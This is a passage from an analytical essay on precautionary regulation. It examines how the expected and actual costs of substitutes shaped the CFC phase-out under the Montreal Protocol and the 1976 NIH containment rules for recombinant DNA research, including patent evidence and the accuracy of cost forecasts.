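| 1979–1981 | The EPA proposes in 1980 to restrict other uses, and industry blocks the proposal | DuPont patents a process for making HFC-134a in 1980; producers end their research by about 1981 |
| 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica | Research has not resumed |
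| 1986 | Treaty negotiations gather pace; DuPont supports a limit on production | Producers return to the subject |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC production by the late 1990s | Producers say that no substitute is proven |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports ozone loss over the northern hemisphere; DuPont says it will stop making CFCs | The main technical advances begin |
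| 1990–1992 | Governments agree in London to end production by 2000, then in Copenhagen bring the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries | Companies replace CFCs in one use after another |

The evidence grew along with the cost of the rules. The aerosol ban came before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. When governments met in Montreal in 1987, they knew about the ozone hole, but scientists still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it. Aircraft measurements tied the hole to chlorine just after the signing, and by 1990 the cause was no longer in serious doubt. The cuts agreed in Montreal therefore only partly anticipated the evidence, and the complete phase-out followed it. This sequence would be expected if cheap measures need less evidence than expensive ones, but it would also have occurred if governments had ignored cost and followed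 the science.

### Spray cans, foams, circuit boards and refrigerators

Replacing CFCs in spray cans required no new chemistry. A pump can deliver hairspray, and a roll-on can replace a deodorant spray. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy. Other large companies followed, so the federal ban of 1978 completed a change already well under way.

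Although the ban cost the public almost nothing, it hurt the few companies that made CFCs. DuPont had hoped to sell a propellant that did less damage to ozone, but its customers and regulators moved too fast for it to bring one to market. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. In the 1980s, DuPont remembered how the ban had hurt its business.

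The American negotiator Richard Benedick thought the aerosol bans also changed minds abroad. In remarks that Pielke reproduces in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011), he says that the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and Australia together cut world CFC consumption by 30 per cent for a time, which showed doubtful governments that controls were workable. He believes governments would have rejected a 30 per cent cut as impossible if anyone had proposed it as a target. His lesson is nearly the opposite of the one from American cars, where Congress set a target and left the method to the companies.

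Foams were an intermediate case. Chemists knew that a good replacement would have to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. HCFCs still damage ozone, but much less than CFCs do. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) reports that companies were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale, and that in 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for fast-food foams and display packaging. Other promising molecules, such as HCFC-141b, had never been used commercially.

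In electronics, the replacement came after the treaty and from outside the chemical industry. Manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean printed circuit boards, and DuPont planned to sell them a chemical substitute. Rather than wait for it, many switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of a large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that the company had expected a ban sooner or later and preferred to move at its own pace. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

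CFCs were hardest to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning. A coolant must vaporise at a low temperature, work with the compressor and its lubricant, and not poison people if it leaks. HFC-134a and HCFC-123 behaved enough like CFCs to be plausible substitutes, but no company had commercial experience with either. Engineers had to find efficient ways to make the chemicals, test them for toxicity, and adapt the equipment. Owners also had billions of dollars' worth of machines that ran on CFCs and would need servicing for years.

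Dugoua describes the cost of cutting CFCs, as it looked in 1987, as a curve that starts low and flat and then steepens. Recycling, better maintenance and removing CFCs from the remaining aerosols could supply much of the first cuts, but a total ban meant replacing the coolants. Industry thought it could manage most of the 50 per cent cut set as the target in 1987. On this evidence, substitutes came before the rule for the cheap reductions but after it for the more expensive ones.

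### Why DuPont came to want a treaty

DuPont made more than half of American CFCs and owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, but by 1986 the business brought in only 2.2 per cent of the company's revenue. In the 1970s it had defended CFCs. It helped pay for academic research into the ozone hypothesis, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

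By the end of the 1970s, DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements, but the company judged them all too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Carmakers had faced the same obstacle with cleaner cars. When the threat of regulation faded after 1980, DuPont ended the research.

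The aerosol ban had meanwhile left American producers with too many factories. Maxwell and Briscoe report that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade and that DuPont had to give its large customers discounts. The substitutes offered a better business. Making them would require complicated chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could afford, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of ordinary CFCs. At five times the price, a company could sell half as much and still earn two and a half times the revenue.

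In June 1986 two scientists at DuPont, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the atmospheric models and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every assumption. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. A domestic law would have shifted more of the market to European firms, as the aerosol ban had done, while a treaty would restrict everyone. In September DuPont announced its support for limits, after the trade association of CFC producers and users had moved toward supporting them.

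DuPont wanted much milder rules than it eventually got. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, and they sought a phase-out within ten years. DuPont preferred 20 or 30 years. It accepted the Montreal targets partly because American law might otherwise have gone further. Congress later taxed the extra profit that producers made when CFCs became scarce. It also restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of the former demand for CFCs.

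Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed public fear of the ozone hole, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. Their account of the commercial motive is plausible, but it relies partly on interviews with DuPont officials years after the event, and the company always maintained that it had followed the science. The two motives are hard to separate because Steed and McFarland's review provided the scientific reason for a cap in the same months that managers saw the commercial advantage of one. In either case, DuPont could accept a treaty without a finished substitute, as long as it believed its laboratories would do better than its rivals' once governments had created the market.

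### Pielke's patents and Parson's breakthroughs

Pielke and Edward Parson, who wrote a standard history of ozone policy, disagree about how much the substitutes influenced the decision. Pielke pointed out in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* that DuPont had identified HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the Montreal signing. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a "billion-pound market". Pielke concludes that DuPont backed regulation because it had substitutes to sell.

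In a reply to the environmental magazine Grist, Parson wrote that once scientists suspected CFCs, any competent chemist could list the likely alternatives, and that within a few years the producers had confirmed they could make them. But DuPont reported in 1979 that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would take ten years to develop. The producers then closed their programmes. The decisive advances were many small ones, for particular chemicals in particular uses, and they began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. Parson says companies did the work because of the threat of those cuts.

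Parson's most revealing example is a workshop the EPA held in 1986. DuPont repeated what it had said in 1979, having done no research in between. People had first taken the message to mean that substitutes were a remote prospect, but in 1986 they took it to mean that several years of work and a higher price would probably solve the problem, partly because environmental campaigners and EPA officials presented it skilfully. Parson thinks this helped the negotiations only a little, but it shows that the perceived cost of a precaution fell even though the technology had not changed.

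Pielke replied that if industry had gone from nothing to rapid deployment in about three years, replacing CFCs must have been "technologically trivial". That underrates the work. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, as Parson accepts, but industry still had the slower task of making them safely and cheaply for hundreds of products. Pielke's evidence is also weaker than it looks. A statement from 1988 cannot show what DuPont expected in 1986, and patents filed around the time the treaty was signed may have been a response to it. His strongest evidence is the 1980 patent, but DuPont gave up the research soon afterwards.

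Parson goes too far in telling Grist that the industry's support for a freeze in 1986 was "not a bit about availability of alternatives". A company that thought replacement impossible would hardly have accepted a cap on a growing product. He traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article whose researchers had interviewed executives at ICI, the British producer. The description fits a paper by Maxwell and his colleague Sanford Weiner. In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe reported only that European producers had feared such a breakthrough.

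The two sides have since moved closer. In his later essay, Pielke writes that technology enabled political action "and vice versa". They still disagree about whether companies had done most of the inventing before 1987, which patent records can help to settle.

### Counting patents before and after Montreal

Dugoua made the first statistical study of the question, released as a working paper (Dugoua, 2021) and later published in an economics journal (Dugoua, 2025). She took 14 molecules, including HFC-134a, that scientists and industry experts had regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched American patents and one large publisher's scientific journals for every known name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

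Both counts were low and nearly flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. Since other things could have encouraged chemical research in the 1990s, she needed molecules for comparison that the treaty did not affect. She chose hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have a similar range of industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She selected the 28 whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend to the substitutes' before 1987. She left out three that companies had proposed as replacements for CFCs.

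Her main method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group. In slightly simplified notation, she estimated

**Countₘₜ = α + β(Substituteₘ × Afterₜ) + λₘ + λₜ + γₜXₘₜ + εₘₜ.**

Count is the number of patents or articles that mention molecule *m* in year *t*. Substitute equals 1 for the 14 CFC substitutes and 0 for the pollutants, and After equals 1 from 1988 onwards. β is the treaty's estimated effect. λₘ accounts for permanent differences between molecules, and λₜ accounts for events that affected all of them in a given year. X describes the subjects of the documents, which Dugoua measured using a program that groups words that tend to occur together. α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

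The estimated increase in patents (β) was about 21 per molecule per year, a rise of roughly 400 per cent from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, the rise was 500 per cent in the 2021 abstract and 576 per cent in the 2023 version's detailed estimate. The increase becomes statistically distinguishable from zero in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

| Method | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
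|---|---|---|
| Substitutes alone, before and after 1987 | 551% | 594% |
| Difference-in-differences | about 400% | 500–576% |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 177% |

The last row comes from a second method, *synthetic control*, which both working versions report. It builds an artificial comparison from a weighted average of real cases. Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as one unit and weighted up to 30 pollutants so that their combined record matched that of the substitutes until 1985. After that, the gap between the two averaged 84 patents and 49 articles a year. As a check, she repeated the analysis as if each pollutant in turn had been subject to the treaty, and few showed a gap as large.

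The lower figures probably better measure how much invention increased. Many patents mention several substitutes, and the difference-in-differences method counts such a patent once for each substitute, so 3,270 patents become 5,999 observations. If inventors began to list more molecules in each patent after 1987, this method would exaggerate the increase. But even a rise of 135 per cent means that patenting was more than double the level expected from the comparison with the pollutants.

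Dugoua also tested whether companies had developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret. Secrecy would have been difficult, because companies had to test a new coolant or solvent with customers to prove that it worked. Companies with finished inventions would also have had strong reason to file as soon as the treaty created a market, since a rival working on the same molecule might file first. A hidden stock of inventions should have produced a burst of applications in the months after September 1987, but monthly applications instead rose gradually. Of the 566 firms that patented after 1987, 87 per cent had never filed on a CFC substitute before, and these newcomers obtained 43 per cent of the patents.

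The one exception is that, in the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, each applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua takes this as a sign that the two companies had a lead in some technologies. But most of their patents came from 1989 onwards, so they did not yet have a finished range of substitutes.

The study measures the combined effect of the 1987 signing, the national ratifications, the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992, and the laws that put them into force, and it cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of the scientific findings of March 1988, which came six months after the signing and made a full ban much more likely. Dugoua shows that patents also rose for six substitutes that had no visible consumer uses, which makes public pressure an unlikely cause. But a scientific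 finding could have influenced companies without public pressure, by leading them to expect regulation. Research that began in 1986, when regulation was only a threat, might also have taken until 1989 to yield patents.

Patent counts also don't measure price or quality. One early patent may matter more than 30 later ones, and a clever invention may not be cheap. The sample does not cover pumps, roll-ons or circuit boards that need no cleaning, so it offers little evidence about the uses in which people gave up CFCs most easily. Most importantly, the study covers what happened after governments decided, so it is not evidence of what they had believed about the cost.

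The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that large treaties succeed only when the costs are so low that countries would do much the same without one. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, disputed this for the Montreal Protocol by comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation. Dugoua accepts that governments agreed only to what looked affordable, but distinguishes costs that are low from costs that people expect to be low. Companies still had to do the research that would prove the expectation right. Once they had, the next round of cuts looked affordable too, and in 1990 governments could agree to the total ban they had failed to agree on in 1987.

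This explanation combines two of the rival ones, since a low perceived cost starts the process and the rule then lowers the actual cost. It also depends on companies believing that the rule will bind them. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it and threatened to ban imports of goods made with them, so a firm could not escape the rule by moving production abroad.

### Methyl bromide and the decade before Montreal

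The same treaty worked far less well on methyl bromide, another ozone-destroying gas, which farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it in 2005, apart from exempted uses, but the United States obtained exemptions that let it keep using the gas well past that date. In 2003, the United States had threatened to leave the treaty.

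American growers and the makers of methyl bromide opposed the ban, and the treaty's technical experts, some of whom had links with the industry, disagreed about whether the alternatives were good enough. The wording of the exemptions helped the opponents. A country could keep using a CFC only if it was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society. It could keep using methyl bromide if losing the chemical would cause serious market disruption and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Unlike refrigerator makers under the CFC rule, strawberry growers could therefore use their costs to argue for an exemption.

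CFCs and methyl bromide fell under the same treaty and did the same kind of damage. Comparing them supports the view that precaution comes easily only where it is cheap, and weakens the idea that a deadline is enough to produce a substitute. But the two cases differed in more than cost. DuPont could expect to earn money from replacing CFCs, while the makers of methyl bromide could not expect to profit from replacing it, and the growers who would bear the loss were an organised group. The comparison therefore fits an explanation based on who pays just as well as one based on how much precaution costs.

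In *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* (2003), Ha-Duong, Mégie and Hauglustaine modelled a world that began phasing out CFCs ten years sooner, and concluded that the extra cost would have been moderate. If they are right, governments in the late 1970s passed up a precaution they could have afforded. That counts against any claim that authorities act early whenever acting is actually cheap.

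The modelling doesn't count against a claim about perceived cost, because the modellers knew that the substitutes would eventually work and officials in 1977 did not. DuPont had warned those officials about jobs, and it soon forecast that substitutes would need ten years of research. Meanwhile, scientific estimates of the eventual ozone loss were falling, from 16 per cent in one report to between 2 and 4 per cent in others. An official who believed both the company and the scientists would have expected regulation to be expensive and its benefit to be smaller than first thought.

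### Forecast and realised cost

In 1979 DuPont forecast that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and by 1986 it expected them to cost five to ten times as much. A 1983 study cited by Dugoua predicted that merely holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent.

Maxwell and Briscoe's findings ten years after the treaty were less dramatic. The new chemicals cost several times as much, but this hardly affected what consumers paid, because the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. As a hypothetical example, if a $500 refrigerator contains $3 worth of CFC and the substitute costs five times as much, the price rises by $12, or 2.4 per cent. Redesigning compressors cost more, but manufacturers could combine it with the introduction of new models if they had enough time.

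Demand for CFCs also fell faster than DuPont had planned, because many users did without such chemicals. The forecasters had therefore been roughly right about the price of a substitute but had overestimated how many people would need one. This evidence shows that the transition was easier than industry had predicted, but not by how much. That would require a measured total cost for the whole phase-out, including redesign, servicing and equipment scrapped early.

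Some drawbacks of the CFC substitutes appeared later. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Weight for weight, HFC-134a warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide does, though much less than the CFC it mainly replaced. According to Skeptical Science's *Science does inform policy making … sometimes*, Velders and colleagues projected in 2009 that by 2050 the warming from HFC emissions could equal 9 to 19 per cent of that from carbon dioxide emissions.

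When the treaty's members considered reducing HFCs as well, they began by discussing substitutes. According to the climate policy organisation C2ES (2015), they asked at a workshop in April 2015 whether alternatives would be available in sufficient quantity, from several suppliers and at reasonable prices, and whether a few companies' patents would keep other companies out of the market. In October 2016 they agreed to phase HFCs down. HFCs had themselves replaced CFCs, and no 1987 estimate had included the expense of replacing them in turn.

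The wider record on cost forecasts is more mixed than the CFC case suggests, so CFCs alone don't justify discounting every industry forecast. In a study published in 2000, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 regulations, most of them American. The predicted total was too high for 14 and too low for only 3. But for the rules of the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, the predicted cost *per unit* of pollution or risk removed was often accurate, and when it was wrong, it was too low about as often as too high.

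The two findings are compatible because the total cost depends on quantity as well as price. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator expects companies to remove 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $500 a tonne, for a total of $50 million. If some companies don't comply and others have less pollution to remove than expected, they might remove only 70,000 tonnes at the same price, for a total of $35 million. The actual cost is then 30 per cent below the forecast even though no new technology has lowered the price, and the public receives only 70 per cent of the expected benefit.

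Harrington and his colleagues found that forecasters consistently overestimated the unit costs of one group of rules, those that used economic incentives such as taxes or tradable permits. These rules let companies choose the cheapest method, even one that nobody had thought of when the forecast was made. The American phase-out of CFCs belonged to this group, since producers could trade their production allowances and paid a tax on what they sold. Its better-than-expected results may therefore not carry over to rules that prescribe a particular device.

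Later reviews reached similar conclusions. The White House budget office examined 47 federal rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. In 2006 Harrington reexamined the evidence with a larger set of rules and also found that both estimates tended to be too high, but he saw no consistent bias in the ratio between them. An official who lowers a cost forecast because such forecasts are usually too high should therefore be ready to lower the benefit forecast too.

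## What containment cost in early genetic engineering

The rules on recombinant DNA also relied on a substitute, in this case a living bacterium that took the place of part of a laboratory. To make recombinant DNA, biologists use enzymes to cut out a piece of one organism's DNA and join it to a *vector*, usually a virus or a small loop of bacterial DNA. The vector carries the piece into a *host* cell, which copies the piece whenever it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut.

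The historian Yi (2025) traces the first alarm to the work of Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University. In December 1970 she began work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in laboratory animals. She and her adviser, Paul Berg, hoped to join its DNA to a bacterial vector and put the result into bacteria. From the summer of 1971, other scientists worried that this might be dangerous.

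### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In a letter published in July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could either evaluate the hazards better or find adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Scientists could therefore end the pause without showing that the work was safe, as long as they could contain the molecules.

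The pause was narrow and short, but the biologists who called for it were interrupting their own field. They proposed it before they knew how large the danger was or what containment would cost. Wilson's account of regulation suggests that they would resist such a rule, since they were among the few it burdened.

In February 1975, 150 people, 52 of them scientists from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants wanted most of the work to go ahead behind suitable barriers. They wanted the barriers to match the estimated risk, start out strict and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments would stay on hold, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using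 toxin genes, and those growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first met immediately afterwards. It adopted the Asilomar recommendations as a stopgap and spent the rest of 1975 writing its own. Most of the critics who wrote in about an early draft thought it too lax. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied to research that NIH funded or carried out, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but they did not bind private companies.

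The NIH rules were considerably stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Read literally, the Asilomar recommendations allowed scientists to put a piece of SV40 DNA that doesn't cause cancer into *E. coli* with minimal containment, but NIH required one of its two highest containment levels for the same experiment.

These rules were made in anticipation of harm. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the National Institutes of Health called the hazards "purely speculative" and said it knew of no case in which the technique had created a dangerous organism.

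### How NIH matched experiments to barriers

The guidelines combined *physical containment*, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with *biological containment*, which makes them unlikely to survive or spread if they get out. The table shows the four physical levels, with the extra costs that NIH forecast in its draft statement.

| Level | Main features | Forecast extra cost |
|---|---|---|
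| P1 | Open benches and standard microbiological practice | Not significant |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments; a safety cabinet for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets | Not significant, as most laboratories had the equipment |
| P3 | Controlled entry; all work with open vessels inside safety cabinets; air that flows inward | About $5,000 for each cabinet, with one for every three workers; about $200 a square foot for air handling, where the building lacks it |
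| P4 | A sealed building or area with airlocks and showers; gas-tight cabinets with built-in gloves; treatment of all air and waste | About $750,000 for a facility with two 10-by-20-foot laboratory modules |

NIH also defined three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 used specified vectors with K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories for decades and that does not usually colonise the human bowel. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile acids (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983). They then had to show that the inserted DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 required additional tests to confirm that the weakened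 strain was safe.

Each experiment needed a physical level and a biological one. The main categories were as follows.

| Source of the DNA inserted into *E. coli* | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 + EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 + EK1 |
| Bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli* | P2 + EK2, or P3 + EK1 |
| Most cold-blooded vertebrates, such as fish and frogs | P2 + EK2 |
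| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 + EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 |

The containment requirements were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans. NIH reasoned that this DNA was more likely to contain viruses that can infect people. If a bacterium made protein from it, the protein was also more likely to act on the human body. NIH lowered the required containment level for DNA from embryos, which are less likely to carry viruses, and raised it for DNA from species that make potent toxins.

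Very little of this was based on measurement. The committee wrote that for the time being the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". It voted eight to four to allow the lower containment level for embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates.

The alternatives in the table are possible because an accident requires a chain of events. In one hypothetical low-risk experiment, NIH put the chance that a bacterium escapes at 1 in 100, the chance that it then survives at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it establishes itself somewhere it can multiply at 1 in a million. NIH had no data on the later steps, such as whether the bacterium would make enough of a harmful protein, so it assumed the worst and set their probability at 1. The chance for any one bacterium is then

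**1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a trillion.**

NIH pointed out that even such a small probability has to be compared with the number of organisms in the experiment. A litre of culture can easily contain a trillion bacteria, so on these assumptions we should expect about one of them to complete the chain.

If the scientists use a weakened strain whose chance of surviving is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected number falls from one to one ten-thousandth. NIH thought good safety cabinets could also reduce workers' exposure by a factor of 10,000. Because the probabilities multiply, cutting the chance of either escape or survival by a given factor cuts the overall risk by that factor.

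A cabinet does not protect anyone if a worker uses it carelessly, but a bacterium too weak to live outside the laboratory is still too weak after a spill. Berg and his colleagues considered such biological barriers the most significant contribution to limiting the spread of recombinant DNA, but warned that scientists must test the strains rigorously before relying on them.

### What a laboratory had to spend

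A six-person research group in a 600-square-foot P3 laboratory would need two cabinets at $5,000 each, or $10,000. If the building had no suitable ventilation, air handling at $200 a square foot would add $120,000, bringing the total to $130,000 in 1976 dollars. Air handling would make up more than nine-tenths of that total.

In a newer building, the same group might pay only the $10,000. NIH noted that many facilities built in the previous decade already had the right ventilation, but few older ones did. It expected renovation costs to keep some institutions out of P3 research. An individual scientist could therefore have learned very little from a national average.

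At $750,000 for 400 square feet of laboratory, the two P4 modules came to $1,875 a square foot, nearly nine times the figure for the P3 group in an old building. A double-door steriliser for the facility cost at least $65,000. Fewer than 30 sites in the United States could potentially qualify as P4 sites, and NIH expected that some would not be available.

Officials considered two alternatives. One was to require P4 for every experiment, which would have effectively banned much of the research because there were so few P4 laboratories. The other was to build a few national P3 centres and send everyone there. These would have been cheaper to build and staff than many separate laboratories, and they could have stood far from cities. But scientists would have had to book time, often for work that needed only a few minutes in the laboratory each day over a long period, and established researchers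 might have crowded out newcomers. NIH left institutions to build their own P3 laboratories and planned to share the P4 ones.

All of these figures are cost forecasts from NIH, which wrote the rules and had an interest in showing that people could afford to follow them. The unit prices for cabinets and ventilation were probably easy to check, but NIH did not estimate how many laboratories would need them, so the figures do not give a national total.

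### A weakened bacterium instead of a building

For DNA from bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli*, scientists could use either a P3 laboratory with the ordinary K-12 strain or a P2 laboratory with a weakened one. The six-person group in the old building could avoid spending $130,000 by using the weakened strain. For animal viruses, an EK3 strain would have let scientists work in a P3 laboratory instead of a P4 one, saving several times as much.

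Every institution has to pay for its own ventilation, but once somebody has developed a weakened bacterium, others can grow copies of it for almost nothing. The participants at Asilomar agreed to give improved strains to anyone who wanted them, and NIH planned contracts to pay for developing and testing them. If 20 groups like the one above used such a strain, they would avoid a total of $2.6 million in building work.

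In 1976, though, most of these savings were still in the future. At Asilomar, biologists had realised they could construct such organisms and expected the first ones soon. The NIH committee certified its first EK2 system only in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Fredrickson acknowledged that the requirements might leave the bacteria so feeble that they would hardly grow even in the laboratory. No EK3 strain existed, and he expected none for some time. Scientists therefore could not yet use the option of P3 with EK3, and those who wanted to study primate DNA from adult tissue needed a P4 laboratory.

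As with CFCs in refrigerators, the decision-makers knew of a plausible substitute but did not yet have one that worked well. The prospect of safer bacteria made it easier to end the pause and accept rules, which fits the view that the perceived burden of precaution matters. The rules then gave biologists a reason to develop the bacteria, as one would expect from technology forcing. One difference is that NIH funded the research as well as imposing the requirement, so it was well placed to judge whether a substitute was coming.

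### Delay, forbidden experiments and foreign rivals

As with the Apollo quarantine, the budget left out much of the burden of the precaution. NIH admitted that doing nothing would have let research proceed faster and made it markedly cheaper in the short run. The guidelines delayed many of the experiments they permitted. A group might have to wait for money and builders, for a place in a P4 facility, for a suitable strain, for the committee to certify that strain, and for reviewers to approve the project. Fredrickson used the word "moratorium" for experiments that depended on EK3.

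The rules banned other experiments outright. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from cells infected with them, make highly toxic substances such as snake venom, or release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. Scientists needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products.

NIH did not estimate the cost of any of this, and doing so would have been hard. Officials thought bacteria might one day make insulin, growth hormone and clotting factors, but they called these uses speculative, as they did the hazards. Talbot cites experiments published between 1977 and 1980 that made somatostatin (a hormone), insulin, growth hormone and interferon in bacteria. The guidelines clearly did not stop the field. It is harder to tell whether they delayed these results by a month or by two years, because we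 don't know what the same scientists would have done without them.

Local opposition added to the delay. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

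NIH had hoped to offer shared P4 laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, but it faced a lawsuit. In May 1977, a resident of nearby Frederick asked a federal court to block the planned experiments (*Mack v. Califano*, 1978). Both sides agreed to wait for the final environmental impact statement. In February 1978, almost nine months after the resident first went to court, the judge refused to block the work (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978).

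Fear of foreign competition influenced the choice of rules, mainly as an argument against a ban. NIH considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research. It rejected the idea partly because other funders, at home and abroad, would continue, so a refusal would reduce the risk without eliminating it and would threaten American leadership in biology. NIH did not raise the same objection to the guidelines.

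One reason may be that other countries were moving in a similar direction. A British working party, an advisory committee of the World Health Organization and a European molecular biology body had each concluded that the research should go ahead with caution. NIH issued its guidelines before completing the environmental review partly to encourage scientists abroad to accept them. A country falls less far behind its rivals when they take the same precaution, and a moderate rule was easier for them to copy than a ban.

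### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to explore ways of applying the guidelines to all research, including that of private companies. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law to do this in 1977. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

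The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to divisions within Congress. Some members wanted a strong law with penalties, and others preferred to trust scientists or leave the matter to local governments. Fredrickson feared that a patchwork of local restrictions or an inflexible national law would stifle research. He had argued in 1976 that the guidelines must be easy to change.

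His preference for flexibility made economic sense. A strict rule costs less when regulators can relax it quickly, just as a temporary restriction cost less than a permanent one in the solvent example. NIH could start cautiously because it expected to revise the guidelines at least once a year. Starting with equally strict rules in a statute would have been a much larger commitment.

NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, when it lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It also added people from outside science to the committees that oversaw the work, and created a procedure for anyone to propose further changes. NIH then revised the rules about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and required advance approval for fewer.

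Talbot, himself an NIH official, attributes the changes to new evidence that the risk was low. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH held further meetings on viruses and plant diseases before it issued the revision. By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of bacterial colonies containing recombinant DNA, and nobody had demonstrated any harm.

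There had been theoretical grounds for optimism from the start, because foreign DNA is usually a burden to a bacterium. NIH calculated in its draft statement that a strain growing 10 per cent more slowly than its natural competitors would shrink from 90 per cent of a population to one part in a million within 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour.

The Falmouth finding is stronger evidence than the lack of recorded accidents. Scientists had worked behind barriers for much of this period, so the barriers might partly explain that lack. NIH had also conceded in 1976 that there was no simple general way to detect an escaped organism, and that a cancer might take years to appear. The conclusion about K-12 concerned the biology of the host, so it did not depend on anybody noticing an accident. It also undercut the case for expensive buildings, because it implied that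 the ordinary laboratory strain already provided much of the protection NIH had sought from P3 ventilation and specially weakened bacteria.

NIH may instead have given way because the rules had become too burdensome. Some scientists had called them onerous before they took effect. The committee began drafting its revisions in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth workshop, and NIH didn't publish a formal plan for assessing the risks until April 1979, after the first relaxation. At first every member of the committee was a scientist, so the burden fell on the members' own profession. The forgone benefits were also becoming easier to see. Bacterial insulin was a hope in 1976, but by 1980 the journal *Science* was writing about a "cloning gold rush".

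Some of what NIH did does not fit this reading well. The experiments it exempted altogether in 1978 were those it thought least hazardous, and the lowest containment levels had never cost much. Exempting them saved more paperwork than construction, though the general lowering of containment levels did spare some groups from having to build. If the aim had been to save money, we would expect the largest concessions to go to work in P3 and P4 laboratories. NIH also made the process slower and more public while it loosened the requirements. It mailed the proposed revision to more than 2,500 people, held a hearing and considered 170 responses.

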